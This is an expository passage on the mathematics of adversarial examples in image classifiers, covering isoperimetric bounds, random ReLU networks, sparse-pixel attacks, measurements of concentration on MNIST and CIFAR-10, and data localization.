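Shafahi and colleagues proved similar limits for images whose n pixels lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that a classifier assigns class c to at most half of the cube of possible images. Let U be the highest density of class c anywhere in the cube, where images spread evenly over the whole cube have density 1. Then a random image from class c is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with another answer, with probability at least

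1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If the attacker can instead change up to k pixels by any amount, the probability is at least

1 − 2U · e^(−k²/n).

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. The images that the classifier assigns to classes other than c fill at least half of the cube, so only a tiny volume lies farther than ε from all of them. An image of class c is safe only if it falls in that volume, which happens with probability at most U times the volume.

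If images are spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a change of length 1 works on at least 99.97% of the class. By comparison, opposite corners of the cube are 28 apart for images with 784 pixels. Changing at most 54 of the 784 pixels works on at least 95% of the class. The number of pixels needed is again of order √n.

If images fill only a small part of the cube, U can be so large that the theorem gives no information. Suppose that each pixel of a "dark" image is a random number between 0 and ½, and each pixel of a "bright" image is a random number between ½ and 1. Each class fills a share 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, so U is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The theorem then guarantees nothing for changes shorter than 9.3 or changes to fewer than 654 pixels. A classifier that compares the mean brightness with ½ separates these classes and is robust. To alter its answer on a typical image, an attacker needs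 a change of length 7 or a change to about 210 pixels.

That robustness depends on the classifier making almost no errors, because the isoperimetric inequality also applies inside the smaller cube that the dark images fill. If another classifier were wrong on 1% of dark images, at least half of the dark images would be within 0.46 of an error, however far away the bright images are.

Shafahi and colleagues also examined whether having more pixels makes robustness harder. They enlarged the MNIST handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. This multiplies the Euclidean length of every image by b, and they proved that the length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by the same factor. But ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which suggests a weakness in their training. In networks trained on altered images,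 the change needed doubled each time the image width doubled.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The photographs were far easier to attack, whether or not the classifiers were trained on altered images. The researchers attribute this at least partly to a lower U, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are less alike than those in enlarged digits.

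### Random networks on real inputs

For random networks, an attacker who can change every coordinate slightly needs a much smaller change, measured by Euclidean length, than one who can only flip bits. When bits take the values 1 and −1, h flips have length 2√h. In the random networks that De Palma and colleagues studied, the nearest input with a different output is about √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away, which is a length of order n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

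If the coordinates can take any real value, a change of constant length is enough to flip the output. For example, the random linear score (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)/√n has an average absolute value of 0.8. A change of length ε in the best direction moves the score by about ε, so the decision boundary is about 0.8 away on average.

| Number of inputs n | Length of the input | Flips needed | Length of those flips | Length of the shortest real-valued change |
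|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 13 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 107 | 20.7 | 0.8 |

The shortest real-valued change moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight, by roughly 0.03 when n is 784. Rounding the coordinates back to 1 and −1 would undo it, so this attack does not work against a classifier that accepts only bits.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for networks with any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. For any input of length √n, a change of constant length flips the sign of the score with high probability. The constant depends on the number of layers and the allowed probability of failure. The argument is that the network is almost linear near the input:

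1. The gradient is the list of the score's slopes in each coordinate. In a ReLU network without added constants, the score equals the sum of each coordinate times its slope.
2. Random weights give the gradient a random direction, which in many dimensions is almost at right angles to the input. If the gradient has length g, the score is therefore only about g in size, although the input has length √n.
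3. If the network were exactly linear, a step along the gradient of length |score|/g, which is about 1, would bring the score to zero.
4. The slopes change when a neuron switches on or off. But a step of constant length is short compared with √n, so few neurons switch and the gradient hardly changes along the way.

If the number of layers grows as fast as a suitable power of n, the score is nearly the same for all inputs, so there are no adversarial examples.

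Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the restriction on very wide layers and allowed many other activation functions. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. The probability that one step along the gradient finds an adversarial example approaches 1 if the length of the step grows with n, however slowly. They point out that isoperimetry explains why most inputs have an adversarial example nearby but not why one step along the gradient finds it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetry to convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition.

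These theorems describe untrained networks, and training can change the distances. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that two-layer ReLU networks are even less robust when trained until they perfectly fit at most about √n examples.

### Is one pixel per class enough?

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that if a ReLU network sorts inputs into m classes, changing about m coordinates is enough to move any input into any chosen class. This proposed limit does not grow with n.

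The first case considered has 20 flat boundaries, which can divide a space into about a million cells, one for each sign pattern of 20 linear scores. Changing one coordinate by a huge amount leads to a pattern that depends only on that coordinate's 20 weights, so it takes about a million coordinates to find one that leads to a particular cell. Two coordinates, changed in different proportions, can reach 40 patterns. Since 250 coordinates form 31,125 pairs, changing two may well be enough to reach a particular cell. In an experiment with 250 coordinates, the pairs reached about 35% of the patterns, and the share rose quickly towards 100% as the number of coordinates increased.

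For a network, the attack works as follows:

1. Choose an input y that the network puts in the target class. Moving from x to y in a straight line makes the m class scores follow a path of straight segments.
2. Go back to x and let only m coordinates vary. Until a neuron switches on or off, the m scores depend linearly on these coordinates, so one can usually solve for the changes that make the scores follow the same path.
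3. Each time a neuron switches, solve the new equations and continue. If the path ends successfully, the altered x has the same scores as y.

Changing the same coordinate thousands of times still counts as one changed coordinate. The procedure can get stuck where a neuron switches, and Shamir and colleagues avoid this by letting one more coordinate vary. The procedure can also stall by taking ever smaller steps, and they leave open whether this can always be avoided.

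The experiment used a network with 256 hidden neurons that recognised handwritten digits with 95.7% accuracy. Changing only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images could make the network classify an image of a 7 as any other digit. No such attack was found with ten pixels. This matches the predicted m + 1 pixels for m = 10 classes, but the result comes from a single small network, and the pixels could take any real value, including values far outside the range from black to white.

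The prediction can be badly wrong when the input values are bounded. The earlier classifier that compares mean brightness with ½ is an example. If pixels can take any value, an attacker can alter its answer on an all-white image by changing one pixel from 1 to −391. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker has to change 392 pixels.

A network can also impose such limits itself. Two ReLU neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which leaves x unchanged between 0 and 1, sets anything below 0 to 0, and sets anything above 1 to 1. If a network clips every pixel this way before adding the pixels up, fooling it on an all-white image requires changing 392 pixels, whatever values the attacker enters. The equations in step 2 then have no solution, because pushing a pixel further out of range has no effect on the scores. So m + 1 cannot be a limit for all ReLU networks. It does not hold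 for random networks on bits either, since the number of flips needed grows with n while the number of classes stays at two.

Very few changes can still flip the output on real photographs. Shamir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing one pixel changed a network's classification of most CIFAR-10 test images.

### Are real images concentrated?

Concentration of measure would make adversarial examples unavoidable for every classifier with a noticeable error rate. Researchers can test on data whether real images have this property. They choose an error rate, such as 5%, and look for a set that contains 5% of the images and has as few other images as possible within the attacker's reach. If most images are near even the best such set, every classifier with that error rate is fragile, but if few images are near some such set, a classifier that errs only on that set would be robust.

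Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, did this for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. They covered dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside them as the error set. Prescott and colleagues instead searched among half-spaces, looking for directions in which the images vary so much that a small step reaches few additional images. Both groups measured the sets on images they had not used in the search.

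| Images and largest change per pixel | Error set outside boxes, before and after the attack | Half-space error set, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Trained networks do far worse. One of the best-known robust networks of the time had an error rate of 12.7% on CIFAR-10, which rose to 53% under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set containing 14.2% of the images that grew only to 29.2% when expanded by the same distance. On MNIST, the error of a network trained in the same way rose from 1.2% to 10.7%, while their best set grew from 1.35% to 8.3%, so the network seemed close to the limit. It no longer seemed close after the half-space results two years later.

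The half-space search is also accurate where the right answer is known. On 30,000 normally distributed points with 784 coordinates, it found a set that grew from 50% to 84.2%, close to the theoretical minimum of 84.1%. The search with boxes found no useful set on the same data.

Concentration does not explain results for Euclidean attacks either. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that contained 5.14% of the images, and only 5.83% were in the set or within a distance of 0.49 from it. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues had already found a half-space that contained 1% of the images and was on average 6.59 away from an image, whereas the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were on average 1.3 away.

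These sets show that a robust pattern of errors exists, but not that a learning algorithm can find a classifier with that pattern. A real classifier's errors can't follow just any pattern, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considers only error sets made up of images whose labels are about as uncertain as those of the images leading classifiers get wrong. For CIFAR-10, ordinary concentration allowed a robust accuracy as high as 90%, and this restriction lowered the estimated limit in every setting. Part of the gap between networks and the theoretical limit may therefore come from images that are hard to label. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry is "likely not by itself" the explanation for practical adversarial examples.

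### Images in small regions

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) derives a condition that the data must meet if a robust classifier exists. It scales the images, each with n pixels, to fit in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier withstands changes of length ε on all but a fraction δ of the data, then for at least one class, all but a fraction δ of its images must lie in a region that fills at most e^(−nε) of the ball. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 10⁻³⁴.

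Almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its surface. An image is safe from changes of size ε only if it lies more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, removing a layer of thickness ε from a region inside the unit ball leaves at most a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball's volume. People recognise images despite small changes, so natural images probably lie in such small regions.

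A robust classifier may not exist even if each class lies in a small region, because two classes could share the same region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if each class lies mostly in its own region and few images of one class come within 2ε of another class's region. The dark and bright images above are an example. This result does not contradict Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, because U is enormous for such data. It also does not provide a way to find the classifier.

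A sequel calls such data "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. The two properties have opposite implications for a defender, but the same data can have both. For example, images with pixels spread evenly between 0 and *a* become more localized as *a* shrinks, but the number of pixel changes needed to get from one half of the images to nearly all the rest stays the same.

The sequel, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024), covers attackers who change k pixels by any amount. The region that holds most of a class can then fill at most C · e^(−k²/n) of the cube, where C is 2 if the classifier assigns half of the cube to that class. For 784 pixels and k = 10, the bound exceeds 1, so it imposes no limit. For k = 100, it is about six millionths. Robustness to a few changed pixels therefore places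 much weaker requirements on the data than robustness to small changes in all of them. Pal and colleagues also built a classifier whose regions are unions of boxes around training images. It gave better guarantees against changed pixels than earlier methods on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images.

### What high dimension still explains

The measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 concern how images are distributed. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) argues that high dimension is still a fundamental part of the explanation because of how random noise behaves. This argument does not require the images to be concentrated, so slow-growing error sets do not refute it.

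Suppose an image is at distance ε from a flat boundary, and we add random noise of a much greater length δ. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, so the noise moves the image towards the boundary by only about δ/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, noise ten times as long as the shortest attack crosses a flat boundary about once in 70 million tries. A classifier can therefore seem stable in every random test and still be easy to attack. This is similar to a random network on bits, where chosen flips work far better than random ones.

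Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and could attack 90% of test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes of various lengths. At least one random change altered the answer on 0.17% of the images at twice the length of the successful attack, 2.6% at five times the length, and 41% at ten times. On larger photographs, with 150,528 values each, even random changes ten times as long as the attack altered the answer on only 2.5% of the images for one network and 1.4% for another.

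The 41% figure is far higher than a flat boundary would allow, since 2,000 tries at one in 70 million would succeed on about 0.003% of images. Real boundaries may bend towards the image in many directions, or the attacks may have been longer than necessary, in which case the boundary is closer than Sutton and colleagues assumed. The flat model explains why noise is much weaker than an attack, but it does not predict how much weaker. It also assumes the short distance to the boundary, which the theories of concentration are meant to explain.

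The result implies that the number of tries needed to find weaknesses with random noise can grow exponentially with the dimension. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because its guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier and does not depend on finding the original classifier's adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, even large random changes to the training images did not make the networks much harder to attack, and accuracy fell sharply.
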